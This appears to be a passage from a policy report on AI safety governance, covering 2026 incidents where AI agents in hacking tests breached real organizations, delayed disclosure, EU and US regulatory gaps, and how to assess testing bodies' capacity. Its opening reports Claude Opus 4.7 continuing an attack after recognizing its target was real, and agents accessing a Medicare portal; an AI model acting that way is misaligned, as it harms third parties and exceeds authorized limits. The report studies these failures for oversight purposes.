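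Irregular may also have lacked capacity. It says existing monitoring tools are poorly suited to these tests, where an agent that attacks something is doing what it was asked. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the security specialist Justin Elze replies that the company should have solved this before offering its services. Irregular also says people can't review so much traffic by hand, yet it lists much more manual review among its main safeguards.

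The Record's other critics point out that Irregular has not said how many incidents occurred, when it will make its improvements, or who is responsible for each. Britain's AI Security Institute, whose own tests also went wrong, published the number of incidents, the models involved and the times of detection, and promised an independent review. According to Semafor's source, Irregular did cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way of containing them. A developer can test whether access is cut off in a few minutes, without relying on Irregular's account.

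The developers share responsibility for the incidents, which cannot be blamed on the connection alone. Anthropic regards its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, which is partly fair, since it had given the models false information. But in the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognized in all four runs that its target was real, and carried on. Anthropic was responsible for training the model to stop, even though Irregular was at least partly responsible for isolating it.

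Anthropic says it will approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". If Irregular does the same, each test will get two full checks.

### The Medicare portal and the duty to notify

In June 2026, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about this in August and reported it to the Australian government on September 10.

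Australia's privacy law requires an organization to notify the regulator and the people affected when someone gains unauthorized access to personal information it holds and serious harm is likely. Here that organization would be the government, though the law might not have required any notification if the agents saw no personal information. The government may not have known about the access. The company did know, but it had no obvious duty under this law to report the access, because the law doesn't require an intruder to report itself.

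The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed that Claude had been in their systems, but Hugging Face detected its breach and announced it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

| Incident | When the developer knew | When it told those affected | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 20 | July 20 | Same day |
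| Three organizations in Anthropic's tests | July 24 | July 27, though Anthropic could reach only two at first | 3 days |
| Medicare portal | August | September 10 | 10 to 40 days |

The last range is wide because it depends on when in August OpenAI found out. OpenAI may have needed time to confirm what its agents had done, and it was investigating several incidents at once. But a national government is easy to find, and a company can give a provisional warning before it has every detail.

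The technical explanation can't account for the delay in telling the government, though it may well account for the access in June. By August, OpenAI had the information, the staff and the means to send a message. The delay might reflect an ordinary backlog, caution on legal advice, or uncertainty over who at OpenAI made such decisions. The last possibility fits the company's promise, in its plan of August 26, to clarify who coordinates the notification of affected parties. But that is weak evidence about this delay, and a single executive who wanted to wait could have caused it just as easily.

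Fortune (2026) reports that no American legislation requires OpenAI to disclose incidents like these. Congressman Pat Ryan says that after the Hugging Face breach, he and a colleague asked the company whether it knew of similar cases, and it refused to answer. State attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents, and Alabama's has sent it a subpoena. Such measures can force the company to release information about a known incident, but they are of little use for one that nobody outside the company has heard of.

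In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Fortune gives the deadlines as 15 days, or two days for the most severe incidents, although Article 55 only requires reporting "without undue delay". The Commission confirmed in September that it had received OpenAI's report on another incident, in which agents hijacked a German wiki. It would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

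The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that these rules may not cover the model that carried out most of that breach, because OpenAI used it only internally. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI sells a version of it. A regulator could therefore have a right to know about one model's part in an attack but not the other's, even though agents running on both used the same message board.

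### ChatGPT under two European laws

EU law can divide responsibility for a product such as ChatGPT before anything has gone wrong. The AI Office supervises the model inside ChatGPT under the AI Act. The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services, including search engines and platforms that carry users' posts. Its strictest rules apply to services that the Commission has designated as very large, a category that requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has reported about 120 million such users for ChatGPT's search feature.

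The owner of a designated service has to assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health or children. The Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, twice the AI Act's maximum for general-purpose models. The Commission enforces both sets of rules, but the AI Office and the team for very large platforms and search engines work separately, with their own cases and specialists.

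Suppose ChatGPT tells thousands of people the wrong date for an election. If the mistake came from a web search, it looks like a matter for the DSA team. If the model produced it without searching, the case under the DSA is weaker, because the answer came from neither a search result nor another user's post. The AI Office could take it up, but might reasonably spend its time on cyberattacks and biological weapons instead. Users may not know which kind of mistake it was, because they see the same chat window either way.

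The AI Act's preamble makes it easier for each regulator to wait for the other. When a model is part of a designated service, officials should presume that the developer has met the corresponding duties under the AI Act, because the DSA already covers them. The presumption ends if someone identifies significant risks that the DSA does not cover. This reasonably spares companies from doing the same work twice. But it also gives the AI Office a reason to assume that its colleagues who enforce the DSA have examined the product, and those colleagues may assume that the AI Office has examined the model.

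This risk is inferred from the wording of the two laws, not from evidence that either team has neglected a case. The gap is easier to close than one between two companies with separate lawyers, because both teams work in the same department of the Commission, where officials can share files and a senior manager can name one team to lead. A single team with both sets of powers might also miss the election error, particularly if it had as few AI specialists as the AI Office has now. But it would have no reason to wait for another team to find out whether the error came from the search or the model.

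## Checking whether a named owner can do the task

Two teams at the European Commission could each take up a complaint about ChatGPT, and a requirement map could truthfully name both. Whoever compiles the map still has to find out what each team can do. The check has six steps and might take a day for one requirement:

1. State the requirement so that outsiders could see it fail.
2. List every body with a claim to the task.
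3. Look for evidence of each component of real capacity: authority, budget, expertise, access and continuity.
4. Identify the limiting component.
5. Find out what the owner did when events tested it.
6. Record the answer with a date and a confidence level.

Checking fifty requirements at a day each would take ten working weeks, so it makes sense to start with the "covered" rows whose failure would do the most harm.

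### Carrying out the steps

"Someone makes sure that frontier models are safe" is a poor requirement, because nobody could tell that it had failed until people were hurt. "Before releasing a model, the company fixes every serious flaw that an outside tester reports" is much better, because one such flaw left unfixed in a released model is a failure, and outsiders can look for it.

The list of owners should include bodies that few people think of as safety organizations, such as a ministry that can block exports. The compiler should also ask each body whether it regards the task as its job, because a director who answers "not really" can save a day's work.

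Evidence about one component is weak evidence about the others, so each needs its own search. If a search finds nothing, the right entry is "unknown", because "none" would be a claim that the owner lacks the component, and that also needs evidence.

To find the limiting component, the compiler can ask what the owner would do with twice the budget, then repeat the question for each other component. Money isn't the limit if the owner would only run more of the same tests, which developers could still ignore.

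The useful occasions for the fifth step are those when doing the task would have upset somebody powerful. An owner that has never faced such an occasion is untested, which is different from having failed.

Confidence levels need definitions, or every entry will be marked "medium". Confidence could be high if the owner recently did the task in a hard case, or if the law clearly doesn't give it a power it needs. It could be medium if the documents agree with an outsider's account, and low if the entry relies on the owner's description of itself. The date matters because entries become outdated quickly. The American testing center had three leaders in four months, so an entry from April would have been out of date by August.

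### Ranking the evidence

Evidence of capacity is stronger when an owner without it would find the evidence harder to produce. For example, a three-month delay that a developer fought in public is hard to invent, so it is stronger evidence than the announcement of a testing program, which a press officer can make in an hour.

| Evidence, from weakest to strongest | What it supports | What could still be wrong |
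|---|---|---|
| A press release | The body claims the task | Nobody has started work |
| An organization chart | The task has a place in the organization | The posts may be empty |
| A budget line | The body has money this year | The money may go to other work |
| Filled posts | People are available to do the task | They may lack skill, time or access |
| A legal power | The body may compel somebody | It may never dare to |
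| A use of that power against resistance | The body can win a conflict | The conflict may have been over something minor |
| A drill or a real event | The components worked together at least once | The next case may be harder |

This order applies to the whole task. For a single component, a lower row may be the best evidence. For example, a budget line is better evidence about money than a court victory.

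The drills in the last row also vary widely in how strong their evidence is. A drill is weak evidence if the testers know the date and the answer in advance. In a better drill, a developer would hand over a model with a hidden fault, and the organizers would time how long the testers took to find it and reach somebody who could delay the release. Even then, the organizers would learn only what that person said they would do, because no launch would be at stake.

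OpenAI did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but this does not count as a use of authority against resistance, because nobody has reported any resistance.

### A worked entry

Suppose the requirement is "someone outside the company tests each frontier model before release and can delay it". The words "tests" and "can delay" are too loose. A stricter version would require that a body the developer neither owns nor pays has the model for at least 20 working days before release, and that the developer doesn't release it while that body objects. The 20 days come from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. If developers published the date the tester received the model, outsiders could spot a failure by comparing it with the release date.

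The obvious owners are the American center (CAISSI), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the EU's AI Office. Private testing firms don't meet the stricter wording when developers pay them. The US Commerce Department belongs on the list because it has restricted two Anthropic models, although the center inside it is responsible for the testing.

| | CAISSI | AISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
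| Best evidence that it tests before release | Agreements with developers | Developers' own reports list flaws it found | None found |
| Best evidence that it can delay a release | None found | None found | A power over models already on the market |
| What happened when events tested it | Other officials made the decisions | No known conflict over a release | Too early to say |
| Limiting component here | Authority | Authority | Access before release |
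| Confidence | High on legal powers, low on the number of tests | High on legal powers, low on informal influence | Medium, since lawyers could dispute the exemption for unreleased models |

The AI Office's limiting component for this requirement differs from the one in its general work. A hundred new specialists would help it supervise models on the market but would make little difference here.

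An ordinary map would have said "Covered: CAISSI, AISI, AI Office". The checked entry is longer:

> This task is partly done. AISI, and probably CAISSI, test some frontier models before release when the developer agrees. Neither can force a developer to hand over a model or wait for results. The US government has restricted or delayed models, but no known rule requires it to consult its testers first. The AI Office can probably act only once a model is on the market. To complete the task, testers would need a right to test every frontier model before release and a way for the results to delay that release. Confidence is high about legal powers and low about the share of releases tested. This entry was checked in November 2026 and will need checking again when the White House publishes its testing framework or a developer refuses a tester's request.

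This requirement would have looked like one of the safest on the map with three government bodies listed beside it. A funder can see from the new entry that hiring more evaluators wouldn't supply what is missing.

### Whether capacity scores predict performance

An entry like this is partly a prediction about how an owner will perform, and AI safety has no good record yet of how such predictions turn out. Public health has such a record because researchers scored almost every country's readiness for an epidemic just before COVID-19 appeared.

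In late 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index, which gave each of 195 countries a score out of 100, using 140 questions and public information. The questions fell into six categories: preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding to them, treating the sick, following international norms, and the "risk environment", which covers conditions such as political stability and inequality. The United States came first with 83.5, and Britain second with 77.9.

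*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) compared the index's scores with results in 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It ranked each country on cases, deaths, tests and recoveries up to May 15, 2020, and averaged the four ranks. The United States came 32nd and Britain 35th. New Zealand, joint 35th in the world on the index, came first. Countries that the index rated better prepared tended to do worse, with a rank correlation of −0.41.

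That was only a few months into the pandemic, and the data were rough. Countries counted tests in different units, recovery rates depended heavily on when each outbreak began, and New Zealand's recorded recovery rate was 124%.

*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) also tested the World Health Organization's own assessment of countries' readiness. Neither measure was a significant predictor of deaths per million up to July 1, 2020. Age was a much better predictor, since each extra percentage point of people aged 65 or over was associated with a death rate about 10% higher. The scores also explained little about how soon countries found their first case, which depended mainly on how many infected travelers were likely to arrive from China.

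One reason to distrust the early comparisons is that the countries that scored well were often rich ones with many old people. These countries also counted their dead more carefully. If 1,000 people per million die in each of two countries, but the better-prepared country records 90% of its deaths and the other records 10%, the better-prepared country will appear to have done nine times worse.

### The 2023 reanalysis

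Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct both problems in data from 183 countries. To deal with under-reporting, they used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes in 2020 and 2021 beyond the normal number, from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME).

To adjust for age, they calculated how many people would have died of COVID-19 in each country if every age group had died at the American rate, then divided that country's excess deaths by that number. For example, if a country had a million people over 65 and nine million younger people, and the American rates were 1% and 0.1%, the expected number of deaths would be 10,000 plus 9,000, or 19,000. If the country had 38,000 excess deaths, its ratio would be 2.

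The index had almost no correlation with excess deaths before the adjustment for age (0.11), but afterwards the correlation was −0.39, so higher scores were associated with fewer deaths. The association remained after Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for national income. A five-point increase in the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.37). A twenty-point increase would therefore be associated with a ratio about 0.84 lower, a large difference given the world average of 1.79. The main analysis used the 2021 edition of the index, published after the pandemic had begun, but the 2019 edition gave nearly identical results.

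The link disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues replaced IHME's estimates of excess deaths with those of the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. For countries that scored below 40, IHME's figures were generally two to three times the WHO's. They suspect that the other two sources rely too much on reported deaths. They may be right, but all three sources use statistical models to fill in countries with poor records, so the result depends heavily on estimates of unrecorded deaths. Three of the paper's eight authors worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index, though the paper does report the comparisons that weakened its finding.

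Other studies give the index some support. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that in the major EU countries and Britain, higher scores went with more deaths per person early in the pandemic (correlation 0.52) but fewer by July 2021 (−0.55). Timing may therefore explain some of the early failure. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* adjusts reported deaths for missing records and age, and finds death rates about 10% lower for every 10% on the index, 300 days after a country's first case, though the estimate is barely statistically significant. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, followed 59 countries to 2024 and found a link only in 2020 and 2021, which weakened when they grouped countries by economic development.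 A briefing from PHCC, a public health group in New Zealand, reports a strong link outside island states and no meaningful one within them. Islands' ability to close their borders may have mattered more than anything the index measured.

### Lessons for scoring owners

Even the favorable correlation of −0.39 means that the index accounts for only about 15% of the variation between countries. It was a little informative across the 183 countries but a poor guide to any one of them. The United States still had the top score in 2021, yet its ratio was only the 41st lowest of 57 high-income countries. A requirement map is about particular owners, so evidence about each one matters more than a score.

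The best predictor was the risk environment, not a count of laboratories or plans. It had a correlation of −0.59 and was the only category that stayed linked to fewer deaths under all three sources. One item within it, government effectiveness, had a correlation of −0.60, accounting for about 36% of the variation, more than twice as much as the entire index. This item measures how well a government makes and carries out policies. In AI safety, the equivalent question is whether the officials or executives around a testing body act on its findings.

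The index is also an awkward case for the minimum rule, which rates an owner by its weakest component. Of the 36 countries that Abbey and colleagues compared, the United States had the highest minimum score, 73.8 for its health system, so the rule would still have ranked it first. Britain would have dropped from second to sixth. Combining the scores differently cannot help if none of them measures what goes wrong. Ledesma and colleagues attribute the poor American response partly to states adopting different strategies and to early rules that delayed testing for the virus.

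They found no significant link between deaths and whether a country had exercised its response plans. This is weak evidence against putting drills at the top of the ranking. The estimate for exercises pointed toward fewer deaths and was larger than the one for having an emergency plan (0.11 against 0.07 for every five points), though it was much less certain. A country can also hold an exercise without passing it.

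### Scoring laws and policies for enforcement

*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, scores 21 AI governance documents, including laws, company policies and international declarations, on 29 types of risk. A document gets 0 for a risk it ignores, 1 for a mention, 2 for specific provisions, and 3 for provisions backed by enforcement, such as audits, penalties or an oversight body.

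The average over all 609 combinations is 0.64. Grouping the risks into eight areas leaves 168 combinations, of which 58% score 0, 30% score 1, 10% score 2, and 2%, or about three, score 3. Almost all the 3s belong to the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act. Franklin concludes that new voluntary frameworks are worth little and that the means to monitor, audit and punish are scarce.

That conclusion is plausible, but the scores don't measure whether anyone enforces the requirements. Franklin scored what the documents require and says that a 3 reflects "intent as opposed to efficacy". Franklin scored the AI Act in April 2026, more than three months before the AI Office could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. By the ranking of evidence above, a 3 shows at most that somebody has a legal power.

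The scores also depend on one person's judgment. Franklin mentions no second scorer, so we can't tell how often another reader would have chosen a different number. At least two of the post's claims contradict each other. Franklin gives Anthropic's safety policy an average of 2.3 in two areas, but also says that no company policy scores 3 on any individual risk, which would make the highest possible average 2. To Franklin's credit, the post includes the scores with excerpts and reasons, and invites corrections.

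Adding a 22nd document that ignores all 29 risks would lower the average from 0.64 to 0.61 without making anyone less safe. One well-enforced law may be enough for a given risk, so the highest score among the documents that apply in a country would be more informative than the average.

Some similar projects check their scorers more carefully. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents before choosing one model to classify more than 950. Even so, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, from the same project, warns that the model misunderstood "governance failure", so readers can't rely on its finding that this was among the most covered risks. A compiler might run a smaller check by asking a colleague to score ten owners independently and discussing every disagreement.

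Ria's *AI Regulation Map* scores 196 countries with an automated system that updates every month. Its enforcement scale runs from rules on paper to routine audits and published penalties, which is closer to what a requirement map needs. But Ria, a software engineer, says she has no policy experience and asks for criticism of the method. The most advanced countries at the time define the top score, so a country can lose points without changing anything. That would be a flaw in a requirement map, where the standard should be whether the owner can do the task.

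### What outsiders can't see

A fair criticism of this procedure is that the most important evidence is often secret. The Global Health Security Index had the same weakness, since it could credit countries only for what they had made public.

Secrecy hides some components much more than others. Laws are public, so outsiders can usually establish whether a body has legal authority. Expertise is harder to judge, and informal influence is harder still. The compiler can also ask the people who deal with the named owner, since a developer's engineers know whether an institute's findings were useful to them. Some questions can be answered without revealing secrets. An institute can answer "When did your findings last change a release?" with a month, and the developer can confirm it with a yes or no. If nobody will answer, the compiler leaves the entry as "unknown", perhaps noting who refused.

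### Bodies that dress up for the score

Once funders use a set of checks, owners will try to look good on them, as governments did when they copied the form of successful institutions. If the map scores owners by the number of tests they run, an institute can run many shallow ones. If it scores them by the launches they delay, a friendly developer can credit the institute with delaying a launch that was already late. Telling compilers to use the scores only for diagnosis may not help much. Haider and colleagues note that the WHO designed its assessment so that countries could track their own progress, but politicians used it to compare countries.

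Evidence is harder to fake when someone other than the owner has to supply it. An institute can't easily arrange for a developer to complain about it in public or for a rival laboratory to confirm its findings. The compiler can also change some of the questions from year to year and leave out a total score, so that an owner gains less from improving one answer. These measures won't stop a determined owner from deceiving the compiler, but they make it harder than it is with an ordinary map, where a press release is enough.

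### Good small teams

Strict checks could also be unfair to a small team that does excellent work. Suppose a team of four specialists tests models for biological dangers. They have the right skills and the developers' trust, but can test only three of the year's ten releases. If the map marks the row as a gap, a funder may start a rival team that tries to hire the same four people.

The compiler should describe the shortage in words. "Capable, but reaches three releases in ten for lack of staff" is as strict as "gap" and far more useful. The compiler could mark a new team "untested" and set a date to check again. The compiler should also send each owner a draft of its entry, allow perhaps two weeks for corrections, and publish any reply beside the entry. The four specialists might reply that they could test all ten releases with six more people, or that a developer has just stopped sending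 them models.

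## Strengthening, replacing or working around a weak owner

If a team of four could test all ten releases with six more people, a funder can easily help by paying for them. An owner that lacks the power to obtain a model is harder to help. A funder or legislature can strengthen such an owner, replace it, or work around it by giving part of the task to another body.

### The argument for strengthening

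City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026) makes the usual case about the American testing center, which is that it has the right focus but needs more capacity. The general argument behind this goes:

1. A mandate takes a long time to create.
2. The weak owner already has one.
3. So the next dollar or expert does more good there than in a new body.

Congress's record supports the claim that mandates are slow. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), would have established an AI center in law. It passed the committee in September 2024 with endorsements from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but more than two years later the center still has no basis in law. Only legal mandates are this slow, since Trump created the Super Intelligence Force with an announcement. A weak owner that needs a new legal power has to wait for the same legislature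 as a new body would.

Existing mandates also vary in value. The EU's AI Office has duties and powers under a law that took three years to negotiate, and a rival would struggle to get anything similar. The American center's duties come from decisions by the executive branch, which can change them without Congress's approval.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. A mandate doesn't show what extra funding would achieve, and funding does the most good where money is the limiting component. More money wouldn't directly give a testing body more authority. The body might gain influence by using the money to do better work, but this could take years.

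### The argument for replacing

A weak owner can do harm just by being listed, because funders and founders then leave the task to it. Existing owners may also defend their territory. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Semafor report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. On this view, it is better to close the weak owner or set up a competitor.

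Besides needing its own budget, a competitor can make the task's other owners less ready to act. It also needs its own director, secure computers and agreements with developers, and it will probably recruit from the same few specialists. Developers that refuse to give the old body their models can refuse the new one too. Closing the old body first is riskier still, since nobody may do the task until its successor opens.

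Much of what deters others from taking on a weak owner's task is the word "covered" on the map, which a compiler can replace with a fuller entry in an afternoon. Replacing the owner makes more sense than strengthening it when the owner neglects the task, conceals what it finds, or has spent years approving whatever developers send, because more money would pay for more of the same behavior.

### The same sum spent in different ways

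Suppose a testing body has a 10% chance of doing its task in a given year, and a funder has $50 million to spend. All the numbers here are invented.

| Use of the $50 million | Chance if budget is the limiting component | Chance if authority is |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the old body | 40% | 12% |
| Set up a new body | 25% | 25% |

If the old body lacks money, strengthening it adds 30 percentage points, twice as much as a new body would. If it lacks authority, the same sum adds only two points, because developers can still ignore its reports. The 25% figure for the new body assumes it has some authority the old one lacks, perhaps because a law created it. If it relied on the same voluntary agreements as the old body, it would probably end up near 12% too.

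A funder who is unsure of the diagnosis can work out how confident they need to be to choose strengthening. If p is the probability that budget is the limiting component, strengthening gives an expected chance of 12% plus 28% times p. This exceeds the new body's 25% when p is above about 46%. The threshold is lower if the new body takes time to open. If it takes two years, the chance is the old 10% for those years and 25% for the next three, which averages 19% over five years. If strengthening works at once, it is then the better choice whenever p is above 25%.

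Finding out which component is limiting before spending the $50 million is worth a lot. If p is 50% and we ignore the delay, a funder who doesn't investigate should strengthen the old body, which gives an expected 26% chance of success. A funder who knows which component is limiting has a 40% chance half the time and a 25% chance the other half, or 32.5% on average. Even a day's checking that gives the right answer only four times in five raises the chance to about 30%, roughly four points higher than without it.

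### H.R. 9363 and the center's budget

The main American proposal for strengthening a weak owner is H.R. 9363, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026. It would give the center a basis in law and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte called this sum "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. Transformer reports that a House rule keeps such bills from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, which was $20 million.

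That is only a third more than the roughly $15 million the center has in 2026, counting its loan. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the center could do much the same work, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". A budget of $100 million would be slightly larger than that of Britain's institute. It would be about 0.12% of the $81.06 billion in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, so Congress could easily afford it.

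The bill's other clauses may matter more than the sum. The June 16 draft of the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) gives the director no regulatory or enforcement authority, and developers would still choose whether to sign agreements. But the White House would have to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy. That would be a real gain, because nobody from the center took part in the first discussions of Anthropic's Mythos. A president could still settle a matter in a phone call, though. The director could also publish evaluations, which officials had told the center to stop doing.

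Another clause could reduce the center's influence by barring government bodies from using information that a developer gave the center to regulate that developer's related activities. Developers will probably share more with the center on those terms. But the clause might block a workaround in which the center finds a danger and passes the evidence to an agency with the power to act. Lawyers could dispute whether the clause covers the results of the center's own tests.

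The draft also lets the Commerce Department hire up to 15 specialists outside the normal rules on pay. With $100 million and the same cap of 15, the center could buy far more computing power but would still struggle to pay the people who know how to use it. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap too, but withdrew it. The act would expire five years after becoming law. If the president signed it in December 2026, it would expire nine months before the last year of authorized funding ended.

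The committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, and no floor vote was known as of early December. An authorization only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money in a separate law. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) reports that a stopgap law keeps agencies at 2026 funding levels until December 11.

House Republicans hope to pass a broader AI bill that would give the center $100 million a year before the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The bill appears to be the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte drafted with Representative Lori Trahan. FedScoop reported the same figure for that draft in June. Any bill that hasn't passed by January 3 will have to start again, in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

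Spending $100 million a year could make a large difference to the requirement "someone tests the models that developers hand over", but either sum would do little for "testers can delay a dangerous release".

### A new parent or licensed auditors

The Great American AI Act would also move the center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Energy, War or State Department instead. Transformer explains that the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety, and that the Energy Department has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

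A move could reduce that conflict and give the center a more powerful patron. It wouldn't require developers to hand over models, and the center might lose staff and momentum while it reorganized. H.R. 9363 would only allow the commerce secretary to study a move, and Transformer didn't expect one any time soon.

The same draft would have the center license and oversee outside auditors of AI models, and would require developers to use a licensed auditor. This would work around the center's shortage of staff, because the auditors would hire many of the specialists. It would also give the center some authority, presumably including the power to refuse a license to a careless auditor. However, developers wouldn't have to follow an auditor's recommendations, so they could release a model right after the auditor found a serious danger in it.

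The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced later, keeps the idea of outside audits. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan was reworking the bill in November and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would add audits of AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. By November 26 she had published a summary of her version but not its text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026).

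### Giving the power to another agency

Two other bills would work around the center by giving authority to agencies that are used to exercising it. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system after a serious incident. A company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day. The department would have to consult Commerce before issuing an order, so the center's findings could influence the decision if Commerce passed them on. The bill was still in committee in late November.

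The American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to certain models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and that the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. The center lacks this authority. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. If the NSA had enough reviewers for only six models out of ten, developers could legally release the other four unreviewed. The bill's sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, argues that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, but a government agency can also run short of staff.

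The case for a new body is stronger when nobody owns the task. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes a proposed national board that would investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, but have no power to regulate. Nobody would face liability based on its findings, which might encourage people to talk. A board like this might establish which OpenAI employees should have acted before the Hugging Face breach, if it could see the company's records.

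### The call for 160 staff at the AI Office

Strengthening the owner looks more promising in the EU, because the AI Office already has legal powers. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the Commission in an open letter to raise the office's staff to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The Czech article doesn't explain how they reached the number or say exactly which staff it covers, and the possible answers differ widely.

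| What the 160 might cover | Staff in mid-2026 | Extra staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| The AI safety unit | 36 to 40 | 120 to 124 |
| The safety and compliance units | 71 | 89 |
| The whole office | About 145 | About 15 |

AI Founders compares the 160 with a team of 36. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 as the size of the unit that evaluates models, so the letter probably concerns the safety unit, which would have to more than quadruple. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* uses the same number for the whole office, which makes the two easy to confuse. It also reports that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units alone.

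The Commission expects about 40 more posts across those two units during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. If it added 40 every year and put them all in the safety unit, the unit would reach 160 in about three years. If only half went there, the unit would need about six years and miss the 2030 target.

The office's workload supports the request. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the August requests for information as formal and binding. One set went to developers and covered safety, security and outside evaluations, and another went to more than 30 companies and covered training data and copyright. The replies are of little use until someone with the right expertise reads them.

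Filling the posts may be harder than funding them. Transformer reports that at least two people left the AI Office for Britain's institute in one year. An office can also have enough staff overall but too few senior people. Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* criticized the office for having no head of AI safety and no lead scientific adviser more than 100 days after it was set up.

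### Whether political will is the real shortage

Some people in AI safety think the scarce resource is political will, meaning that those who make and enforce policy are willing to accept the downsides of acting. They argue that companies and governments already know of many cheap precautions and don't take them, so more research would mainly identify more precautions that go unused. They also say that more staff wouldn't be enough, because officials who ignore a small team of testers can ignore a larger one too.

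The American center fits this view well, since it had respected experts but little influence over the decisions on Anthropic's models. Brussels offers some support too, since more evaluators can't decide for the Commission's leaders whether to strengthen regulation. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarizes a New York Times report that the leaders had not decided, partly because of the economic cost if other countries didn't follow.

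The AI Kill Switch Act shows that determination doesn't substitute for technical advice. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. But the bill covers systems that companies offer to others, and excludes incidents during structured testing. The breach began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the law might not apply to the incident that gave it momentum. Better technical advice could fix this quickly.

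The argument can also be stretched to treat any shortage of staff or money as a lack of will, because a determined government would have paid for more. That may be true, but it doesn't help a funder choose between training evaluators and persuading ministers. A more useful question is what would happen if the minister became fully committed tomorrow. If she could then solve the problem with a signature, the shortage is will. But if she would still need two years to find and train 100 specialists, expertise is a separate shortage, and somebody should start on it before she is convinced.

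Political will also comes and goes. Bullock told Transformer that policy tends to change slowly, with short bursts of legislation, and that the next burst might come after "some scary thing happens". The November elections may have started one. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had strongly influenced their choice of candidate, though some were probably thinking about their electricity bills. Legislators in a hurry tend to use the bills and agencies they already have. If a funder waits for political will before building capacity, the burst may therefore end before the new staff arrive.
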